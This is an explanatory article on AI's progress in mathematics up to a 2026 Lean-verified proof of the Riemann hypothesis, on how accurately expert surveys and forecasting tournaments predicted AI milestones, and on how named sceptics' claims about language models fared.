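At the 2025 IMO, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit. Both scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The olympiad's markers graded Google's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Tao warned at the time against comparing such scores too directly with those of students, who would also do better if they had more time or could submit the best of several attempts.

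Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. In that problem, the task was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2,025 by 2,025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. The natural idea is to leave the diagonal uncovered, which takes 4,048 tiles. A cleverer arrangement takes only 2,112, and the solver must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer. Familiar methods do not suggest this arrangement, so some people took the failure as a sign that models lacked creativity.

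That gap closed a year later, when several systems scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI progress. Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* lists models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu among them.

### Recall, search and the first open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and setters choose them to be solvable in a few hours. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, gave this kind of progress limited weight in December 2025. *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025), in the Taiwanese science magazine 科學人, reports her view that mathematics depends on proofs that survive logical checking. She also said that language models made mistakes on basic questions and that proof software was far from able to handle her own research.

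The same article describes results on problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. For number 367, Wouter van Doorn proposed a counterexample that depended on an unproved identity. Tao gave the identity to Google's Gemini Deep Think, which proved it in ten minutes. Tao then simplified the proof, and Boris Alexeev used the program Aristotle to translate it into Lean in two or three hours. Days later, Aristotle proved a version of number 124, which had been open for almost 30 years, without human help.

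Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the Erdős problems, was impressed that the system had also formalised the proof on its own. But he found the proof short and fairly easy, and thought it might have been in the training data. Tao called such problems the lowest-hanging fruit, while accepting that AI had reached the threshold of original research. Okazaki (2026), in *AIはどのように考えて話すのか?*, reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system, solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems. This success rate supports Tao's description. With so many problems to try, a system can look strong by finding the few that people had neglected.

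Other results were harder to dismiss as recall. Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem with techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry, which he found elegant and surprising (The Decoder, *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*). From September 2026, AI helped settle hundreds of long-standing problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

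### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers *s* is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to all other complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. This controls how evenly the primes are spread. There is a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below *x*, and the hypothesis implies that its error is at most a constant times √*x* log *x*.

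On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that excludes zeros from part of the region where they might have been. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof consists of some 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. On 21 November specialists from the Lean community and from Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, used several independent checkers and confirmed that the proof was valid and that it proved the right statement.

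Alpöge says he chose the approach of combining two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. His main example concerns an older proof of a similar result, with polynomials in place of whole numbers, that uses Sergei Stepanov's method. The method uses a function that vanishes many times over at each point being counted. A function of limited complexity can vanish only so many times, which limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. Claude proposed getting the same effect from a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, it suggested a chain of length √*X*.

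Recall cannot be the whole explanation, since there was no earlier proof to remember, but it may explain where many of the ideas came from. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things "that people had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. At first sight, he thought the ideas in the full proof were completely different. Search must have contributed too, because Lean lets a model discard failures easily. But a blind search through possible proofs would never reach one of this size, so Claude must have had some way of telling which ideas were promising. Alpöge's example looks much like reasoning by analogy, which is how mathematicians often describe their own work.

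People's understanding of the proof is further behind. Alpöge admitted that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad, a number theorist, criticised him for releasing a proof he did not fully understand, while Steven Strogatz of Cornell saw the result as the pinnacle of mathematical research (both in *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026)). James Maynard of Oxford told reporters he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

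### What remains open

Mathematicians do not yet know how much of the proof is new, or how short it could be. Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay, because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work. The rules also require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

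It is also unclear how well a model would have done without Alpöge, who picked the problem and the starting idea, which few people could have done. Writing for other mathematicians may be another weak point. When Planned Obsolescence asked in August 2026 whether AI could produce a paper for a leading journal from scratch, several people replied that it could find the proofs but could not explain them well enough.

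The methods behind these results work best when software can check the answer, which it cannot do for most tasks. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planned Obsolescence reported in August 2026 that it had found no example of an AI agent organising a wedding from start to finish, and no clear example of one organising a child's birthday party.

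## What dates did experts and forecasters give?

In 2016, machine-learning researchers expected AI to write a good school history essay by about 2023 and to match the best students in the Putnam, a North American university mathematics competition, by about 2051. They were roughly right about essays, but their Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late. Several later surveys and tournaments produced forecasts that can now be checked, and most underestimated progress in language and mathematics. The size of the error depends a lot on how the organisers worded the question and who judged whether a machine had done the task.

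### The 2016 survey

The survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) went to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) responded in May and June 2016. They differed only slightly in seniority and country of origin from a sample of those who had not responded.

The questionnaire covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and each researcher received four at random. The researchers estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording.

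Half of the researchers gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The best-known dates are medians (middle answers) from the researchers who gave years, for a chance of 50%:

- Seven years, or 2023, for a history essay that would get high marks and pass a plagiarism check.
- 35 years, or 2051, for doing as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam.
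- 50 years, or 2066, for routinely and autonomously choosing and proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish.

These dates come from far fewer than 352 people. Only 42 researchers considered the essay, 45 the Putnam and 31 the theorems, and only about half of them gave years, so the 2023 date for essays is the median of about 20 answers.

The researchers who gave probabilities were much more cautious. Their median chance of a good essay by 2026 was 25%, although anyone who thinks a task has an even chance by 2023 should give it more than 50% by 2026. AI Impacts found this pattern in most of the questions. Grace and her team did not know which wording gave better forecasts, so they used both. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which gave about 2026 for the essay, 2050 for the Putnam and 2060 for the theorems. How accurate the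 2016 forecasts look therefore depends on which set of dates is used.

### Scoring the forecasts

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked all 32 tasks in February 2023 and gave the forecasts a Brier score. This is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability somebody gave to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better.

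For example, the researchers' answers for three of the survey's tasks implied a 90% chance that by early 2023 a machine could win at poker, a 50% chance that one could learn to sort very long lists of numbers, and a 10% chance that one could write a good history essay. Levermore rounded each probability down to 10%, 50% or 90%, the three the survey had asked about. He judged that machines had done the first two tasks but not the essay. The penalties are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, so the average is 0.09. If the essay counts as done, its penalty rises to (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the average to 0.36.

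Over all 32 tasks, the researchers scored 0.21. Answering 50% to everything gets 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gets about 0.33. Levermore judged that machines had done ten of the tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. When he multiplied the times they expected tasks to take by 1.5, the score worsened to 0.27, and when he divided them by 1.5, it worsened to 0.29. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31. So the researchers seem to have had some idea of which tasks were easier, and no strong bias towards early or late dates.

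This is a modest success, and it depends on a few close decisions. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, which became 0.21 on 3 March 2023 when he changed his verdict on two tasks. He now judged that beating the best players at the video game StarCraft had not been done, but this didn't affect the score because a forecast of 50% gets the same penalty either way. He also now counted explaining a program's moves in a computer game as done. The researchers' answers implied only a 10% chance of this, so the penalty for that task rose by 0.80. Divided among 32 tasks, that is 0.025, which accounts for the whole change.

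The history essay was another close call. Levermore found no documented case of a ChatGPT essay getting high marks. One reader asked a history teacher to mark one, and it got 5 out of 9, a decent pass for British students aged 14 to 16. GPT-4 came out a few weeks later, and Levermore thought it could do the task. Counting the essay as done would raise the researchers' score to 0.24, and one more such change would make their forecasts worse than always saying 50%.

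The survey's wording is also a problem, because it asked what labs *could* do, while Levermore could only check what they had publicly done. The researchers had expected AI to beat people at the game Angry Birds by 2020. Levermore counted this milestone as a failure, although labs may not have tried very hard to reach it.

### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same tasks. It contacted about 4,271 researchers and 738 replied, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Scott Alexander compared the two surveys' forecasts with what had happened by June 2023.

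Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, at first thought the researchers surveyed in 2016 had predicted astonishingly well. By his count, they had expected six tasks too early and six too late. The 2022 survey weakened that impression, because machines had done nine tasks earlier than its median dates and none later. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

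The 2022 respondents gave future dates for some tasks that programs could already do. They expected a program to beat leading poker players in 2027, although Pluribus had done so in 2019. They also expected programs to sort unfamiliar images into groups and write simple sorting programs in 2025, but programs had been able to do both since 2021.

Respondents may have assumed that the survey wouldn't ask about tasks machines could already do. Alexander checked this with five tasks that he and two other judges thought ChatGPT could do when it came out, about three months after the survey. Respondents had expected these tasks to take between four and ten years. This is good evidence against their forecasts, and the survey's definition makes it stronger, because if OpenAI could release a program that did these tasks within three months, they were already feasible when the survey asked about them.

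The count of nine tasks early and none late still makes the 2022 survey look less accurate than it was. Its earliest median date was 2024, so no task could have been late by June 2023. Alexander's tables are also inconsistent. He counts transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as done when he marks the 2016 survey, but not when he marks the 2022 one. Counting them as done both times would raise the number of early tasks from nine to eleven.

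A better measure is whether the researchers predicted the order of the tasks correctly, since this does not depend on the overall speed of progress. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they predicted and the actual order. The researchers expected Angry Birds to come first, but machines still had not done it.

### Do people always give the same distance ahead?

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had no real model of progress and picked a number of years that sounded reasonable. He thinks that in both surveys they gave a few years for tasks that seemed easy, five to ten for harder ones and several decades for the hardest. He compares this with Platt's law, the joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. Somebody who always says "seven years" would have predicted essay-writing AI in 2023 if asked in 2016, which would have looked very accurate,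 and in 2029 if asked in 2022, which would have looked foolish.

If he is right, forecast dates should move one year later with each year that passes. If people instead have a definite date in mind and learn nothing new, the dates should not move. Over the six years from 2016 to 2022, the typical date moved three years later, halfway between these two predictions. The average moved only about one year later, because the dates for three tasks became much earlier: by 29 years for publishable theorems, 24 for the Putnam and 14 for a bestselling novel.

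A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 and again asked about the same 32 tasks. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Alexander's account predicts that it would move one year later. Because a year had also passed between the surveys, the average wait had shortened by about two years.

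Researchers evidently do revise their forecasts after striking events, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out since the previous survey. The fixed-distance account therefore fits people who have not followed the relevant research better than it fits forecasters in general. This would also explain why the 2022 respondents did not know about recent results, since many worked on unrelated problems. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and her team found that this had little effect on the answers.

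The forecast dates for human-level AI follow a similar pattern, but depend even more on how the question was worded. The surveys asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, whereas it would have moved six years later if forecasters had kept it the same number of years away. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

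Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which should come no later than every task. Their combined date was 2138 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. On the 2023 question about tasks, respondents asked for years put an even chance 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The gap between the two wordings is larger than the 13-year shift that made the survey well known. Each survey used both wordings, so the shift was probably a real change of opinion, but the 2047 date is a compromise between two very different answers.

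### Forecasts and outcomes to December 2026

The table updates some of the language and mathematics tasks. The 2016 and 2022 dates are the simple medians Alexander used. Outcomes up to 2023 follow his verdicts, and later ones are based on results in earlier sections and the Putnam result below.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a simple sorting program from a description and examples | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
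| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a history essay that gets high marks at school | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent person with no training | 2023 | 2027 | 2025 at the latest |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
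| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for a top journal | 2066 | 2037 | Partly done by 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem without human help | Not asked | Not asked; 2050 in the 2023 survey | Solved in 2026 with a mathematician |

The translation date is deliberately cautious. The survey's standard was only that of a bilingual person with no training in translation, and by that date the best system was matching professionals in many languages. Machines probably met the survey's standard earlier for many languages.

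The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, in which the best student had scored 90. DeepSeek did not test the model under contest conditions, but the survey did not require this.

The verdict on the two mathematical research tasks can depend on a few words in their descriptions. One requires a machine to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. Models can now find proofs of that quality, but mathematicians still usually choose the problems. The other, from the 2023 survey, is to solve a famous open problem "without more input from humans". Levent Alpöge picked the approach for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof does not strictly meet this condition. A strict judge could mark both tasks as not done, but the forecasts of 2050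 and 2066 would still look much too late.

The 2016 researchers forecast language tasks reasonably well but were too pessimistic about mathematics by decades. The 2022 researchers did better on mathematics. Their date for the Putnam was only about two years too late, perhaps because Google's Minerva had just done so well on the MATH benchmark. They did worse on language, expecting machines to take years to do things that ChatGPT did that November.

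The forecasts for individual tasks also give mixed support to the fixed-distance account. The expected wait for questions with no definite answer was ten years in both surveys, as Alexander would predict. But the wait fell from seven years to three for a history essay, and from 35 years to five for the Putnam.

### Benchmark contests and superforecasters

One possible reason for the surveys' errors is that the respondents were experts on AI, not on forecasting. People known as superforecasters might be expected to do better, because they have been unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments, often on subjects outside their own field.

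In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH by June 2022, and Minerva scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected about 57%, and the best score was 67.5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says the results were far into the upper tail of what the forecasters had thought possible.

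These errors are large, and they are hard to blame on the judging because benchmark scores leave much less room for argument than a task like "write a good essay". The forecasters knew that MATH scores would rise, but not how quickly.

Steinhardt ran another round for 2023, and forecasters underestimated progress again. Reviewers disagree about who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* ranks Steinhardt and users of the forecasting site Metaculus first and the superforecasters last. It notes that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters had not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The two claims may refer to different groups of experts, since Steinhardt's own forecasts do not show what most researchers would have predicted.

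A larger comparison supports the view that superforecasters did worse on AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks in those questions, tests reading comprehension on long passages.

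| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave the olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, nearly four times the superforecasters' 2.3%, but the two groups' Brier penalties are similar. The penalty is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 for the experts and (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters. Both penalties are large because both groups thought the result very unlikely, and it happened.

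Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the participants lacked a major piece of evidence. But PaLM and Minerva had already appeared, and machines reached olympiad gold less than three years later. The four questions were also not independent, because they concerned the same technology, and anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would probably get all four wrong.

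Across all 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution about new technology made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

The typical participant also did no better than a simple program that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen, so "no change" was a very good guess. That guess would have been badly wrong for the AI benchmarks, so the overall result doesn't mean forecasters should have expected AI not to improve.

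### Crowd forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone make forecasts and combines them, giving more weight to people with better records. Between December 2018 and December 2019 it ran a tournament on AI with the AI Index, a project that tracks progress in the field. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the crowd had an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had been settled. The 2016 researchers answered different questions, so the crowd's score may be lower, which is better, than their 0.21 because its questions were easier rather than because it was more skilled.

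Alexander describes a fairer comparison, in which the forecaster Vasco Grilo scored Metaculus against a simple formula that predicts events from how often they have happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by an average of 1.25 points over 1,373 yes-or-no questions, and by 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. So its AI forecasts were useful, but less so than its forecasts in general, unless the AI questions were harder.

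The crowd's long-range dates changed a lot. One popular question asks when a single AI will be able to do all of a set of tasks that includes passing the SAT, interpreting ambiguous sentences, playing a video game and passing a Turing test. The forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 came out in 2020, rose by about 15 years and then fell sharply around April 2022, when Google announced PaLM. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it. Alexander could find no good reason for the rise, and some users thought the crowd should have expected PaLM's results. The crowd reacted to news, but not very consistently, which is a different failure from always predicting a date the same number of years away.

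Metaculus also asked about the same achievement with added conditions. Its question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had a median date of June 2026 at one point. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had a median of November 2025, though only 15 people had answered. These forecasts may date from different times, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. The conditions also affect scoring, because the OpenAI and Google DeepMind models that reached gold in July 2025 were not yet open to the public. Their results could settle the tournament's question and leave both of these open.

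### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Around the start of that year, AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked people to predict benchmark scores and some of AI's wider effects by the end of the year. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reports that 421 people took part. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and most were junior. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than the researchers in the earlier surveys.

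The first column of scores includes results that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a standard set by human experts.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
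| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other two. Some people who underestimated the Cybench score thought labs would avoid publishing high scores, because such scores would suggest that their models could help hackers.

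These forecasts were easier to make than the earlier ones, so they don't show that people had become good at forecasting AI. The participants had to look only one year ahead, while the 2016 researchers had to look ahead by decades. The participants could also see that reasoning models had just begun to raise scores very quickly. On FrontierMath, o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened, more than half of the rise that forecasters needed to predict. Nobody in Steinhardt's 2021 contest had seen a similar jump on MATH. And because the survey's participants chose to take part, their answers do not show what a typical researcher would have predicted.

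Even benchmark results leave some room for judgement. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecasters' error from about 6 points to about 13. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested.

Forecasters did worse on questions about the world outside benchmarks. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true value was probably about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only about $19 billion.

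Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier penalties are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, so the forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to measure forecasting skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

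People who expected human-level AI before 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no relation between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100. A good record of forecasting next year's test scores is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's date for human-level AI is right.

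## What did named sceptics predict, and were they right?

Named sceptics' predictions are easier to check than those of survey respondents, because most of the sceptics gave reasons and a few bet money. Some claimed that machines of a certain type would not do a task, such as beating the world chess champion. Others claimed that a machine could do the task without understanding anything. A machine that does the task refutes the first kind of claim but cannot refute the second.

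Many sceptics believed both that models could not perform certain tasks and that models did not understand, and they kept the second view after the first was proved wrong. That is reasonable if they held both from the start. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make no prediction about performance. Responding to a 2026 essay in *Nature* which argued that AGI had already arrived, they say that doing well on tasks, even solving open problems in mathematics, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. No test score could disprove that claim, so their article should not be counted among the failed predictions.

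### Chess

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016) found a possible reason for such optimism. Some researchers of Simon's generation believed that whoever understood the essence of great chess would also have found the core of human intelligence. They were treating chess as what researchers decades later would call AI-complete.

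The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked hopes for artificial intelligence in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. He pointed out that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten a well-known chess program, and that programs still could not play decent amateur chess. He thought this was because a program has to count through possibilities, which multiply rapidly, whereas a good player sees at once which part of the board matters and examines a few moves there.

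Two years later Mac Hack, a chess program Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, beat Dreyfus. AI researchers enjoyed this, and people have often said since that Dreyfus had predicted no machine would ever play good chess. He answered that he had described only the programs of 1965.

Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's date. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), the strongest programs of 1968 were still well below master level, and no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. His theory held up less well, because Deep Blue won largely by counting through possibilities, up to 200 million positions a second. After the match, Dreyfus argued that this method works in chess because the rules fix every legal move, and that everyday life is not like that. This was a reasonable claim about what the victory meant, since Deep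 Blue could only play chess.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no chess program would be able to beat every human player. He speculated that a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. He was in effect calling chess AI-complete, and Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997.

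When Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in February 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

### Hofstadter's questions to GPT-3

In June 2022 Hofstadter, who had criticised Google Translate four years earlier, wrote about GPT-3 in *The Economist*. He and a colleague had asked it nonsensical questions. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. When asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. Hofstadter called the program "cluelessly clueless" because, he wrote, it had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about.

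GPT-3 did give these answers, but the test was flawed because GPT-3 continued text, and a list of questions normally continues with answers, not objections. Within days, a LessWrong user repeated the experiment with an instruction to reply "yo be real" to any nonsense question, and GPT-3 then mostly distinguished the nonsense questions from the sensible ones. It therefore had some ability to recognise nonsense questions, but showed it only when instructed. Chatbots released later that year usually objected to such questions without that instruction.

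A year after the article, Hofstadter changed his mind. In a podcast interview in the summer of 2023, he called the experience traumatic, because some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had never expected computers to rival human intelligence so soon, and now feared that they would far surpass it. He still had a low opinion of much of what they wrote. In *The Atlantic* that July, he criticised an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice as sounding nothing like him.

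### An octopus and a table

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more careful argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. They argue that a system trained only on words cannot learn this relation.

In their illustration, two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and after a while it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. A then invents a coconut catapult and asks B to build one and report how it works. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, and can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who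 has some sticks and asks for help making a weapon, and the octopus can't give any useful advice.

Bender and Koller included two tests that anyone could repeat. They gave GPT-2 the message "Help! I'm being chased by a bear!", followed by a mention of sticks and a request for advice, and its continuations would not have helped anybody. They also gave it "Three plus five equals", and it did not continue with "eight". They argued that this sum was beyond any pure language model.

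Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic was out of date before they presented it at a conference. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, released in May 2020, reported that the model added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. GPT-3 was a pure language model in their sense, because it was trained only to predict text. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about fending off a bear.

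The bear example is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than the addition example. Their octopus had read only the messages between two castaways, while language models have read a vast number of pages, many of them about bears. A fairer reading of the thought experiment is that no amount of text connects words to things. Bender still holds this view and defended it in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. A model's good advice does not refute her definition of meaning, but that definition has not helped anyone predict which tasks a model would fail.

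In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. His reason was that no text in the world explains this.

GPT-4 answered questions like this easily in March 2023, about 14 months later. LeCun was probably right that people seldom write this fact down. But he overlooked how often they write about its consequences, such as drinks spilling when somebody bumps into a table, and a model can learn the fact from those.

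By 2023 the transcript of the interview was on the web, so the original question was no longer a reliable test, but that can't explain why models also handle new variations of it. LeCun continued to argue that text gives a machine a poor model of the physical world, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company whose systems learn from video and other sensory data. The table example does not settle whether this is the best way forward.

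### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, tried to build a test on which memory would not help. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough practice data, and that what matters is how efficiently a system learns something new. His test, ARC, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Every square of the answer has to be right.

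Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to tackle ARC, and for several years he looked right. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far better model, scored about 5% in 2024. In June 2024 he still argued that language models mostly retrieve memorised patterns, so making them larger would not help much with new puzzles.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump, and said o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before. He did not consider it AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on part of the public puzzle set, and the version it released in April 2025 scored about 53%.

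Chollet was right that larger models alone would not solve ARC, but reasoning models such as o3 did. Whether o3 counts as a language model is partly a matter of taste. Chollet had expected progress to come from combining neural networks with a search through possible solutions, and he thought o3 was doing something similar.

Chollet and his colleagues then released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The leading models scored below 10%, while ordinary people who tried the puzzles got about 60% right. Eleven months later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. A third set, released in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and the leading models initially scored below 1%. As the second set showed, a low starting score is a poor guide to how long a test will stay hard for models. In August 2025 Chollet said that he now expected AGI in about five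 years, where he had previously thought about ten.

### Marcus's tests of GPT-3

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, is the best-known sceptic of language models. In August 2020 he and Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in *MIT Technology Review*. They gave GPT-3 the beginnings of short stories to continue.

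Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 on 157 problems and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. In one problem, you pour yourself some cranberry juice, absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, and can't smell it because you have a cold. GPT-3 continued the story by having you drink it, then added, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer finds a stain on his suit trousers just before going to court and remembers that his bathing suit is clean. In GPT-3's continuation, he wears the bathing suit to the courthouse.

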